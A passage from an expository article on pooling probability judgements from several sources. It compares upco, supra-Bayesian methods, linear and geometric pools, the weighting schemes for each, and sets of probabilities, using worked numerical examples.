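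Upco's result also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice gives probability 0.5 to each of 8 and 9 April. If you apply upco to "8 April" and "not 8 April", her 0.5 counts as neutral and your probability for 8 April stays at 1/365. If you apply it to all 365 days, your probability for 8 April correctly becomes 0.5.

The same problem affects coin tosses. Suppose two people with flat priors each see 70 heads in separate sets of 100 tosses of the same coin. Each has a probability of 0.696 for heads on the next toss, and multiplying and normalizing these probabilities gives 0.84. The correct answer is 0.698, because together they have seen 140 heads in 200 tosses. Multiplying and normalizing their distributions over the coin's bias instead gives Beta(141, 61), which has this mean. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence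 of others*, credit Dietrich with the result that, for opinions about an objective chance, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, conclude that people should combine their evidence instead of their probabilities. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and Beatrice 3 in 10. Their joint evidence is 33 heads in 110 tosses if they saw different tosses, but 30 in 100 if Ahmed's tosses include all of Beatrice's. This is clearly the best approach when people can describe what they know, but it helps much less with the doctor whose judgement draws on years of practice.

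### The order of consultation

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for upco on the grounds that the order in which one hears two sources shouldn't matter. If someone who is 40% confident that candidate X will win an election reads a columnist who says 80%, upco raises her confidence to 73%, while averaging the two would raise it to 60%.

She also has to adjust her related opinions, such as how likely her party is to win a majority. If E is the claim that X wins and H is any other claim, the usual method, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is

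new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

She keeps her opinions about what would follow if X won or lost, and changes only how likely she thinks each result is. She then reads another column, which gives candidate Y, in a different race, a 60% chance of winning. With upco, she multiplies her probabilities for the outcomes each column bears on by the probabilities that column gives.

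| Outcome | Initial weight | Column on X | Column on Y | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 3 | × 8 | × 6 | 0.62 |
| Only X wins | 1 | × 8 | × 4 | 0.14 |
| Only Y wins | 2 | × 2 | × 6 | 0.10 |
| Neither wins | 4 | × 2 | × 4 | 0.14 |

Her probability that Y wins ends at 0.72 whichever column she reads first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If she instead averaged her current probability with the reported one each time, she would end at 0.59 after reading about X first and 0.63 after reading about Y first.

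Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always has this property and meets four conditions. When the other person reports 0.5, raising one's own probability must raise the result. Small changes in a report must not make the result jump. Two reports of 0.5 must combine to 0.5. Swapping the two people's probabilities must not change the result. They regard this last condition as perhaps the most restrictive, since one source is often better informed than another.

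The condition about two reports of 0.5 needs at least as much scrutiny. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends planning a beach trip in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If two of them check separate forecasts and both forecasts give 0.5, each has found evidence of bad weather, and the corrected rule gives a 0.2 chance of sun. The order of the reports doesn't affect the result under either this rule or upco, because both multiply by a fixed likelihood ratio for each report. The argument from order therefore supports multiplying, but it favours upco over the corrected rule only for claims that an uninformed person would give a probability of 0.5.

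### Treating the reports as data

Both rules are special cases of a more general method. The decision-maker treats the reports themselves as data and updates on them:

posterior odds = her own prior odds × P(reports | claim true) / P(reports | claim false)

Robert Winkler and Peter Morris developed this approach in the 1960s and 1970s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa named it supra-Bayesian. The decision-maker can account for sources that are overconfident, biased or dependent on each other when setting the two probabilities. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of basketball fans who are too optimistic about their own team. If a typical fan says 0.6 when there is no particular reason for hope, the decision-maker treats 0.6 as a neutral report and divides a fan's odds by 1.5.

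Dennis Lindley and Simon French later worked with models in which the reported log-odds follow a normal distribution. Suppose the prior is 0.5, and write xᵢ for the log-odds that source i reports. If the claim is true, each xᵢ has mean m and standard deviation s. If it is false, the mean is −m and the standard deviation is the same. In either case, every pair of sources has correlation ρ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for all k reports is then

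(2m/s²) × (x₁ + … + xₖ) / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For a single source, this is (2m/s²) × x₁. If the source is well calibrated, so that 80% of the claims it gives 0.8 are true, the result must equal x₁ itself. That requires 2m/s² to be 1, which leaves

combined log-odds = (x₁ + … + xₖ) / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0, the combined log-odds are the sum of the sources' log-odds, which is upco. With ρ = 1, they are the average, and further sources add nothing. In between, k sources count as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. The table shows the combined probability when every source reports 0.8.

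| Correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

If the correlation is 0.5, a thousand sources provide no more evidence than two independent ones. Averaging many guesses of the emperor's height is limited in the same way. The relevant correlation is between the sources' errors, given the truth. Good sources also agree because they are right, which is no reason to discount them.

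If the sources share a prior other than 0.5, the same division applies to the difference between each source's log-odds and the prior log-odds. With a prior of 0.3, two reports of 0.8 combine to 0.97 if the sources are independent, but to 0.89 if their correlation is 0.5.

In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) considers a case where the overlap between two experts' evidence is known exactly. An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles, one of them secretly marked. The first expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others drawn at random, so her probability that the marked marble is white is the share of white marbles in the jar. Before the second expert looks, someone replaces some or all of the nine unmarked marbles with a fresh random draw. If all nine are replaced, upco correctly combines the two reports. If fewer are replaced, the experts share some evidence, and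 the gain from hearing both is smaller.

Weatherson found that the gain grows almost in proportion to the number of marbles replaced. He therefore suggests guessing what share of the evidence is independent and using it to take a weighted average of upco and the geometric pool, which for a single claim averages the log-odds. For two reports of 0.8 with half of the evidence independent, this gives (0.94 + 0.80)/2, or 0.87. The normal model with a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.86, so this shortcut seems good enough for most purposes.

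### Overlaps within a group

Overlaps are harder to handle when some members of a group share evidence that others lack. Dietrich imagines three jurors, one of whom heard the first witness, another the second, and the third both. Suppose the prior odds of guilt are even, each witness's testimony triples the odds, and each juror has also noticed something the others did not, which doubles them. The jurors then report odds of 6, 6 and 18. Multiplying these gives 648, which is too high because it counts each witness twice. The correct odds are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72.

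Dietrich divides by the odds that someone would reach from the doubly counted evidence alone, which here are 9. To find these odds, the jurors who heard the same witness have to meet and agree on what that testimony implies. He also mentions the simpler option of telling everyone about both witnesses before they report. Each juror would then report odds of 18, the shared prior odds would be 9, and the ordinary rule would give 18³/9² = 72.

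Opinions can also overlap when people talk before reporting them. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two peers at 0.6 talk to each other, apply upco and both move to 0.69. If a third person at 0.8 multiplies in both new opinions, she ends at 0.95, but with the original opinions she would have reached only 0.9. Giving each new opinion a weight of 1/2, as an exponent on its odds, restores the 0.9. Similarly, five peers whose opinions are worth three independent ones could each get a weight of 3/5.

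Dependence can strengthen the evidence as well as weaken it. Three players are each dealt one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and the player with the king wins. Players A and B look at their own cards, and each reports a probability of 0.5 that C will win. A and B would each report 0.5 only if they didn't have the king, so the two reports together make it certain that C has it. With a prior of 1/3, the corrected rule gives only 2/3, because it assumes the reports are independent, which the deal rules out.

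### Published posteriors in a hierarchical model

Multiplying posteriors makes sense only if all the studies are about the same quantity. If each study has its own success probability, the published posteriors can enter a hierarchical model instead. Blomstedt, Mesquita and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses*, take the ordinary model and put each study's posterior where its likelihood would normally go. Write φ for the parameters of the common distribution, θⱼ for the true value in study j and πⱼ for its published posterior. The updated distribution for φ is then

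new q(φ) ∝ q(φ) × ∏ⱼ ∫ p(θⱼ | φ) πⱼ(θⱼ) dθⱼ

Each integral measures how well a given φ predicts the values that are plausible in light of study j. The result doesn't depend on the order of the studies, and nobody has to rerun the original analyses, which can save weeks of computing.

The formula also works for uncertain yes/no outcomes. For example, a Beta(2, 2) distribution for a success rate has a mean of 0.5. Observing one success raises the mean to 0.60. If instead someone reports a probability of 0.8 that the trial succeeded, the mean rises to 0.56, and a report of 0.5 leaves the mean at 0.5.

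The drawback is that each study's prior enters the model along with its data. Experiment D had no successes in 8 trials, and its posterior enters as 0 successes in 8 trials if its prior was flat, but as 1 success in 10 trials if its prior was Beta(2, 2). Blomstedt and colleagues regard carrying the priors over as a benefit, because a study's prior may contain expert knowledge that is not in its data. That is reasonable if the experts in different studies know different things. But if all the studies use the same default prior, the model counts it as new data each time, and Gelman's advice to divide it out is better.

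### When the likelihoods are unknown

The main objection to the supra-Bayesian method is that hardly anyone has the likelihoods it needs. Easwaran and colleagues imagine being introduced to a professor from a distant university. You have reason to respect her opinion, but you had not assigned probabilities beforehand to what she might say. The number of possible reports also grows very quickly. With two claims and two peers who report in steps of 0.1, a full analysis needs probabilities for more than 300,000 combinations. Dietrich calls the approach general and elegant but shares this worry.

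One reply is that the decision-maker needs only the likelihood ratio for the reports she actually receives, not the full likelihoods, and she can estimate that ratio from a track record. Suppose a forecaster has said 0.8 for 40 of 100 claims that turned out true and for 10 of 100 that turned out false. The forecaster's next 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 4, regardless of how often the forecaster gave each of the other probabilities. Correlations between sources are harder to estimate, because the same sources must all have answered a long list of questions.

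A simple formula doesn't avoid the problem either. Someone who uses upco implicitly treats the sources as independent and a report of 0.5 as neutral. Babic and colleagues accept that their method gives no procedure when the underlying evidence is hidden, but point out that it can still serve as a benchmark for judging which answers are reasonable.

The decision-maker can try several plausible assumptions and see whether her decision changes. For two reports of 0.8 and a prior between 0.3 and 0.5, correlations from 0 to 1 give combined probabilities from 0.80 to 0.97. A doctor who would start treatment at any probability above 0.7 can do so without knowing the prior or the correlation more precisely. With ten reports of 0.8 and a prior of 0.5, the range is from 0.80 to 0.999999, so the probability of a mistake could be anywhere from one in five to one in a million, depending almost entirely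 on how independent the sources are.

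## Averaging probabilities: linear and geometric pools

Multiplying reports can give badly wrong results when nobody knows how independent the sources are. Averaging is more cautious, since ten reports of 0.8 average to 0.8 however much the sources overlap. The two common ways to average can give very different results when the reports are whole distributions.

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. If source i gives an event A the probability Pᵢ(A) and has weight wᵢ, the pooled probability is

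w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe three epidemiologists who think that polio will be eradicated by 2030 with probability 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Equal weights give 0.5. If the third works on other diseases and gets a weight of 1/5, while the others get 2/5 each, the result is 0.46.

The geometric pool multiplies the probabilities and uses the weights as exponents. It needs a list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. For each outcome ω,

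pooled P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

where c makes the results sum to 1. The probability of a larger event is the sum over its outcomes. For a single yes/no claim, this is the same as averaging the log-odds. With equal weights, the epidemiologists' pooled probability is 0.49, close to the linear result. The gap is wider for small probabilities. Reports of 1% and 10% give 5.5% with the linear pool and 3.2% with the geometric pool.

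### The two coin samples

Two people with flat priors each watch a different 100 tosses of the same coin. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30, so their posteriors for the coin's bias (its probability of heads) are Beta(71, 31) and Beta(31, 71). The table compares the equally weighted linear and geometric pools of these posteriors with the correct posterior from all 200 tosses.

| Distribution for the bias | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of a bias between 0.45 and 0.55 |
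|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| Geometric pool, Beta(51, 51) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 69% |
| All 200 tosses, Beta(101, 101) | 0.5 | 0.04 | 85% |

The linear pool has peaks near 0.3 and 0.7 and gives very little probability to the values that the joint evidence favours. The geometric pool has a single peak at 0.5 and is exactly what someone with a flat prior would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. It has the right centre but uses only half the evidence.

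This is true in general. Suppose two people share a prior density f(p) for the bias p. One sees k heads in m tosses and the other sees l heads in n different tosses. Their posteriors are proportional to

f(p) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k) and f(p) × p^l × (1 − p)^(n − l)

The geometric pool with equal weights is proportional to the square root of their product:

f(p) × p^((k + l)/2) × (1 − p)^((m + n − k − l)/2)

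This is the posterior of someone who started from f and saw (k + l)/2 heads in (m + n)/2 tosses. The prior is correctly counted once, because its two exponents of 1/2 sum to 1. Robert Winkler in 1968 and Peter Morris in 1983 noted the result for beta priors, and Pettigrew and Weisberg prove it for any prior and for dice with any number of sides. If the two people have different priors, f becomes the geometric pool of those priors.

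The geometric pool loses more evidence when it combines more people's distributions. An equally weighted geometric pool of the flat-prior posteriors for experiments A to E is Beta(12.2, 17.4), as if there had been 11.2 successes in 27.6 trials. Its mean is 0.41, the same as with complete pooling, but its standard deviation is 0.09 instead of 0.04.

Larger exponents restore the lost evidence. If both exponents are α, the pool counts α(k + l) heads in α(m + n) tosses, so every toss counts fully when α = 1. The pool with α = 1 is called the multiplicative pool. It also counts the prior twice, so we have to divide by the prior once unless the prior is flat.

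Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that exponents of 1 can be disastrous if the same people pool repeatedly. Suppose you toss a head, I toss a tail, and we pool. Then we each toss a tail and pool again. With exponents of 1, we both hold one head and one tail after the first round, then add a tail each, so the second round gives two heads in six tosses, although we made only four tosses and got one head. With exponents of 1/2, the result is half a head in two tosses, which is the correct proportion of heads.

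The same result explains surprising findings from simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven. Members of a group tossed a coin privately, updated their opinions and pooled them geometrically with others whose opinions were similar enough. The groups' beliefs were more accurate when members departed from Bayes' rule by giving a bonus to the hypothesis that best fitted their own tosses. According to Pettigrew and Weisberg, the bonus partly compensates for the evidence lost in pooling. Large bonuses worked best in a group of 50, where each toss counts as only 1/50 of a toss after everyone pools, but in a group of five the best bonus was zero. If everyone in a group of 50 pools with everyone else, members can correct the loss exactly by counting each private toss 50 times.

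### Predicting the next toss

A person's probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of her distribution for the bias. If both people started from Beta(a, b) and saw m tosses each, their predictions are (a + k)/(a + b + m) and (a + l)/(a + b + m). The average of these is

(a + (k + l)/2)/(a + b + m)

which is also the mean of the geometric pool. Pooling the distributions geometrically therefore averages the predictions arithmetically. In the coin example, the predictions are 71/102 and 31/102, and both methods give 0.5.

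This depends on the samples being the same size. Suppose that experiments A (2 successes in 10 trials) and E (33 in 60) share one success probability. With flat priors, their predictions for the next trial are 0.25 and 0.55, which average to 0.40. The linear pool of the two distributions also has a mean of 0.40. The geometric pool has a mean of 0.50, the same as complete pooling, because the narrower distribution from E has more influence. Someone who has only the two predictions would need the sample sizes to improve on their simple average.

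### Conditions on a pool

Philosophers and statisticians often choose between pools by listing conditions, or axioms, that a good pool should meet. Preserving agreement is the most obvious one. If everyone reports the same distribution, both pools return it. But if people agree only about one event, the geometric pool can change its probability, as in this example from Elkin and Pettigrew:

| Outcome | Rodrigo | Stefan | Geometric pool |
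|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.243 |
| Light rain | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.243 |
| No rain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.515 |

Rodrigo and Stefan both give "no rain" a probability of 0.5. The linear pool leaves it at 0.5, but the geometric pool raises it to 0.515. When they disagree about an outcome, the geometric mean of their probabilities is lower than the arithmetic mean, so the geometric means sum to less than 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the probability of "no rain", on which they agree.

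Another condition, eventwise independence, requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the reported probabilities of that event. The linear pool meets it, but the geometric pool does not, because its probability of "no rain" also depends on how each person divides the probability of rain between heavy and light. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the condition on practical grounds, since it prevents anyone from changing a panel's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. But they find it implausible for an artificial event such as "snow or wind", where the separate opinions about snow and wind seem relevant too.

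External Bayesianity requires that pooling and updating give the same result in either order. We can add numbers to Elkin and Pettigrew's example of a horse called Sugar. Daniel is 90% sure that Sugar won yesterday and gives her a 60% chance of winning today if she did. Fang is 10% sure that she won yesterday and gives her a 20% chance of winning today if she did. Both then learn that she won yesterday. If they update first, their average for today is 0.40. If they pool first, the linear pool gives 0.5 to a win yesterday and (0.54 + 0.02)/2 = 0.28 to wins on both days, so updating gives 0.28/0.5 = 0.56, and the linear pool is therefore not externally Bayesian.

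Albert Madansky proved in 1964 that a linear pool of two people avoids this conflict only if one person has all the weight, or the two agree about the evidence or about what follows from it. The geometric pool always avoids it. Updating multiplies each person's probability for outcome ω by the same likelihood L(ω), and

L(ω)^w₁ × … × L(ω)^wₙ = L(ω)

because the weights sum to 1. With exponents that sum to 2, evidence that both people have seen would count twice. The exception is evidence that simply rules some outcomes out. Its likelihoods are 0 and 1, which stay the same when raised to any positive power. Elkin and Pettigrew define external Bayesianity only for this kind of evidence, so on their definition the multiplicative pool passes as well.

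According to Dietrich and List, if a group violates external Bayesianity, someone could manipulate its opinion by choosing when to disclose a fact. Elkin and Pettigrew are less worried. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that pooling and then updating gives the same answer as updating and then pooling, if each person's weight is changed in proportion to how probable they thought the evidence was. Here, the new weights are 0.9 for Daniel and 0.1 for Fang. This seems right, since Daniel expected the result and Fang did not.

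The last condition is preserving independence, which the linear pool fails to do. Suppose one person thinks a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, another thinks 0.1, and each treats the tosses as independent. The linear pool gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of two tosses, but it gives two heads a probability of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence requires. Under the pool, heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more likely. This is reasonable if one of the two people is right and we don't know which, because the first toss is evidence about which one.

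The geometric pool of the four possible sequences keeps the tosses independent, but pooling over a more detailed list of outcomes can make them dependent. Suppose two forecasters give rain a probability of 0.5 today and tomorrow, independently, so both give two wet days a probability of 0.25. One thinks two wet days would bring a flood with probability 0.9, and the other says 0.1. If the list separates two wet days with a flood from two wet days without one, the geometric pool gives two wet days a probability of 0.17. The pooled probability of rain is 0.44 on each day, so independence would require 0.20. Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should preserve every judgement of independence, because some are accidental and reflect no insight into causes.

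For three or more outcomes, and leaving aside pools that give one person all the weight, the results are:

| Condition | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves agreement about a whole distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Preserves agreement about a single event | Yes | No |
| Uses only the reports about the event | Yes | No |
| Gives the same result before and after updating | No | Yes |
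| Always preserves independence | No | No |

### Theorems that single out each pool

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that with at least three outcomes, only linear pools meet eventwise independence and preserve agreement about whole distributions. The main steps are short. Let A and B be events that can't both happen, and let x and y be the lists of everyone's probabilities for them. By eventwise independence, the pooled probability of A is some function D_A(x). Probabilities of exclusive events add up, so

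D_A(x) + D_B(y) = D_(A or B)(x + y)

If everyone holds the same distribution and it gives B probability 0, the pool must also give B probability 0, so D_B(0) = 0. Setting y to 0 then shows that D_A equals D_(A or B), and setting x to 0 shows that D_B does too. All three are therefore a single function D that satisfies D(x) + D(y) = D(x + y). The only such functions that are never negative are weighted sums. The weights must sum to 1 because the pool must give probability 1 to any claim to which everyone gives probability 1.

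The argument doesn't work with only two outcomes, because "A or B" is then certain. This is why averaging log-odds meets both conditions for a single yes/no claim.

The theorem also implies that each person must have the same weight for every event. If we trusted one forecaster about rain and another about snow, the two probabilities could sum to more than 1 even when only one of these can happen. For example, if the first gives rain 0.6 and the second gives snow 0.7, the sum is 1.3.

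A similar argument leads to the geometric pool if we start from ratios. Suppose the pooled ratio of any two outcomes' probabilities depends only on the ratios that people report for those outcomes, and never falls when all the reported ratios rise. The ratio of a to c is the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so the rule must turn products into products. The only rules that meet these conditions are products of powers of the reported ratios, and the exponents must sum to 1 if the pool is to preserve agreement. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021), in *Combining probability distributions*, attribute a theorem of this kind to a 1984 publication by Christian Genest and colleagues.

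De Carvalho and colleagues also describe the geometric pool as the only externally Bayesian one. Dietrich and List explain that this isn't quite true, because the weights could depend on the reports in certain ways. Excluding such weights requires further axioms, which they consider technical and not compelling in themselves. The condition on ratios is easier to understand, but it applies only to the outcomes on the chosen list.

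### Why the list of outcomes matters

*Average probabilities, not log odds* presents a case against the geometric approach. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and three experts give these probabilities:

| Expert | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Averaging the log-odds separately for each event gives 32.5% three times, a total of 97.5%. The linear pool gives 1/3 to each.

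One reader replied that we should rescale the three results to sum to 1. A true geometric pool already does this, because it is defined over a list of outcomes. Over the list A, B and C, it gives 1/3 to each. The 32.5% comes from using three different lists: "A or not A", "B or not B" and "C or not C".

The post objects that the probability of A then depends on which other questions we ask. It is 32.5% if we ask only about A but 33.3% if we also ask about B and C. Dividing the alternatives to A into smaller outcomes can raise A's probability but never lower it, because the geometric mean of a sum is at least as large as the sum of the geometric means. Someone who wants a high probability for A can therefore try to raise it by listing the alternatives in more detail. This is a serious weakness when there is no natural list of outcomes.

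For a coin's bias, the natural set of outcomes to pool over is its possible values, and the geometric pool of two densities is the same whether we describe the bias as a probability or as log-odds. But the pool still changes if we list only the results of the next toss. For experiments A and E, the pooled success probability is 0.39 if we pool over "success or failure" and 0.50 if we pool over the possible biases. Pooling over the biases uses the widths of the distributions, so it is better whenever people can report them.

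### The dispute about recovering evidence

Linear pooling can also give probability to outcomes that someone has ruled out. Suppose two people initially agree on the probabilities for two coin tosses, giving 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed order. One sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails.

| Sequence | After seeing heads first | After seeing tails second | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
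|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Together they know that the sequence is heads then tails. The linear pool gives a probability of 2/3 to sequences that their combined evidence excludes, while the geometric pool gives the right answer.

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that this always happens when everyone starts from the same prior, which gives every outcome some probability, and each person updates on a fact that rules out some outcomes, then reports a full distribution. The correct answer is then the prior updated on all the facts together. Baccelli and Stewart show that a pool gives this answer in every such case if and only if it matches the geometric pool in all of them, while the linear pool gives it only when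 everyone has learned the same thing.

The proof has two cases. If any person has ruled out an outcome, the product contains a zero and the pooled probability is zero. If nobody has, each person's probability for that outcome is the prior divided by a number that is the same for all the remaining outcomes. The weights sum to 1, so the product is proportional to the prior, and rescaling gives the correct posterior. Any positive weights with this sum give the same result.

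The geometric pool gives an outcome probability zero if any one person does. This is usually considered a defect, but here it is how the pool uses the evidence, because people give zero to the outcomes they have ruled out. It can also move the pooled probability of an event outside the range of the individual reports. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes. One person learns that the outcome is 1, 2 or 3, and another learns that it is 1 or 4. They give "1 or 3" probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2, but the pool gives it probability 1, since only outcome 1 is left. A mistaken zero would eliminate an outcome just as completely, but the theorem excludes this by assuming that everyone learns only truths.

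Pettigrew and Weisberg object that other pools pass the same test. The harmonic pool, for example, multiplies two probabilities, divides by their sum and rescales. It gives the correct answer in all these cases but differs from the geometric pool elsewhere. For reports of 0.9 and 0.5 on a yes/no claim, the harmonic pool gives 0.79 and the geometric pool gives 0.75. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which pool to use when nobody has ruled anything out.

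When people have different priors, the geometric pool gives the pooled priors updated on the joint evidence. Someone who wants to learn from another person's evidence but keep her own prior would do better to note which outcomes the other person has ruled out and ignore that person's remaining probabilities, though it would be easier to ask what the other person saw.

These objections greatly reduce the practical value of the theorem. The coin samples show its limits most clearly. If two people pool their probabilities for every possible sequence of tosses, the geometric pool recovers all their evidence, but if they pool their distributions for the bias, it recovers only half. Seeing a toss gives probability zero to every sequence that conflicts with it, and the square root of zero is still zero. Tosses can make a bias of, say, 0.4 less likely but never rule it out, and taking square roots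 weakens such evidence.

Baccelli and Stewart themselves caution that the geometric pool needs far more information than the linear pool, which can work from everyone's probability for a single event. If we only want to know how much more likely one event is than another, people can report their probabilities for only the outcomes in those two events, but that is still a lot to ask.

### When each pool is appropriate

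Dietrich and List think the right pool depends on its purpose and on what information people share. They justify the linear pool on procedural grounds, as a fair summary of a group's opinions, but not as a way to reach the truth. They recommend the geometric pool when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, for instance after a full discussion. The pool should then preserve agreement, and new information reaches everyone at once, as external Bayesianity assumes. When people have separate private information, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities. Independent evidence for the same conclusion should make the group more confident than any one member, so the pool should not preserve agreement.

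Their verdict on the linear pool is too harsh. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case in which it is exactly right. One expert's probabilities take account of all the available information, the others add nothing, and we can't tell which expert this is, even after hearing the reports. If wᵢ is the probability that expert i is the fully informed one, then by the ordinary rules of probability, the probability of A is w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A). The two-peaked distribution for the coin would be correct if one sample came from this coin and the other from an unrelated coin, and we had no idea which. Raiffa's change of weights also makes sense in this case, because an expert who predicted the evidence better is more likely to be the fully informed one.

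According to the post, averaging log-odds is never right. A reader answered with a simulation in which experts watch the same stream of evidence but each stops at an unknown time. The ideal would be to copy the expert who watched longest. Extreme forecasts tend to come from those who watched longer, and averaging log-odds gives these forecasts more influence. In the simulation, averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

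How much influence an extreme probability should have depends on its source. Suppose nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth says 1 in 10. The linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a great bargain, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1 in 20 million. A commenter on the post replied with a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate how likely you are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess from the length of the sequence, and the tenth looks it up and finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus has it. The probabilities could be the same in both cases, so you need to know about their sources to tell which pool is better.

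### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the natural choice when nothing distinguishes the sources. Otherwise, more reliable sources should get larger weights. In a linear pool, a weight can represent the probability that its source is the right one to follow. In a geometric pool of beta distributions, the pooled parameters are weighted averages of the individual parameters, so a source's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its sample size.

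De Carvalho and colleagues compare several ways of choosing weights for a geometric pool. The maximum entropy method makes the pooled distribution as spread out as possible. The minimum divergence method keeps the pool close to the individual distributions by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. They also treat the weights as unknown and give them a prior. One of their examples uses six studies of HIV among men who have sex with men in Brazil, with 653 infections among 4,396 people and rates from 7% to 24%.

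| Weights | Pooled rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 15.0% | 12.5% to 17.6% |
| Proportional to sample size | 16.2% | 13.7% to 18.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 24.2% | 20.4% to 28.2% |
| Minimum divergence | 13.4% | 10.7% to 16.3% |
| Unknown, with a prior | 14.4% | 6.6% to 25.3% |

Maximum entropy gives all the weight to the study with the widest distribution, which is odd because that study is the least precise. Minimum divergence uses only two of the six studies. Weights proportional to sample size count size twice, because a larger study already has a narrower distribution. Equal weights give almost the same rate as adding up the counts, 14.9%. None of the first four intervals reflects how much the rates differ between studies, so a hierarchical model would be a better choice for these data.

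An analyst who puts a prior on the weights can learn them from new data. In another example, four experts estimate a device's probability of survival at 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70, and the device then survives 9 of 10 tests. One version of the method starts with equal expected weights and updates them to 0.26, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.23. The expert who said 0.90 gains the most, but ten tests are too few to change the weights much.

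Learned weights can also give misleading results. De Carvalho and colleagues imagine five experts whose distributions for a success probability have means of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. After observing 5 successes in 10 trials, they weight each expert by the probability that expert's distribution gave to the data. The expert at 0.5 gets 71% of the weight and the expert at 0.2 gets less than 10%, but the geometric pool of the original distributions with these weights has a mean of only 0.31. This is because the distribution of the expert at 0.2 carries as much information as about 400 trials, compared with 24 for the expert at 0.5, so even a small weight on it has a large effect.

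These weights are right for a linear pool if one of the five experts is correct and all were equally likely to be, although De Carvalho and colleagues treat them as a gold standard. A linear pool of the experts' updated distributions with these weights has a mean of 0.51. In a geometric pool, the data can't reliably identify a very confident expert who is right, because almost any weight on her distribution produces a pool that fits the data well.

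## Sets of probabilities and the existence of a joint distribution

The pools described so far replace the reports with a single distribution, so the result doesn't show whether the sources agreed. Two reports of 0.5 have the same average as reports of 0.1 and 0.9. Another approach represents the group's opinion by a set of distributions, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. If one person gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and another 0.4, the group's probability is the interval from 0.2 to 0.4.

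The set can contain only the members' own distributions, or it can also contain every mixture of them that a linear pool could produce. The epidemiologists gave the eradication of polio probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, so the smaller set has only those three values, while the larger one has every value from 0.2 to 0.7.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, defend the larger set, building on work by the philosopher Isaac Levi. They distinguish the agreement people need before investigating a question together from the agreement they may reach afterwards. If one person puts a probability at 20% and another at 40%, they agree beforehand only that it is at least 20% and at most 40%. Adopting the average of 30% would commit them to a probability that neither believes and for which they have gathered no evidence. The mixtures stay in the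 set because each is a compromise that the investigation might support.

### Conditions that sets can meet together

With three or more outcomes, a rule that pools reports into a single distribution must give one person all the weight if it is to preserve agreement, compute each event's probability only from the reports about that event, and always give the same result whether updating comes before or after pooling. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the set of all mixtures of the reported distributions meets all three conditions without favouring anyone.

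To update a set, we apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and drop any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose again that Daniel is 90% sure that the horse Sugar won yesterday and gives her a 60% chance today if she did, while Fang's figures are 10% and 20%. A mixture with weight w on Daniel, updated on the news that Sugar won yesterday, gives a win today the probability

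(0.54w + 0.02(1 − w)) / (0.9w + 0.1(1 − w))

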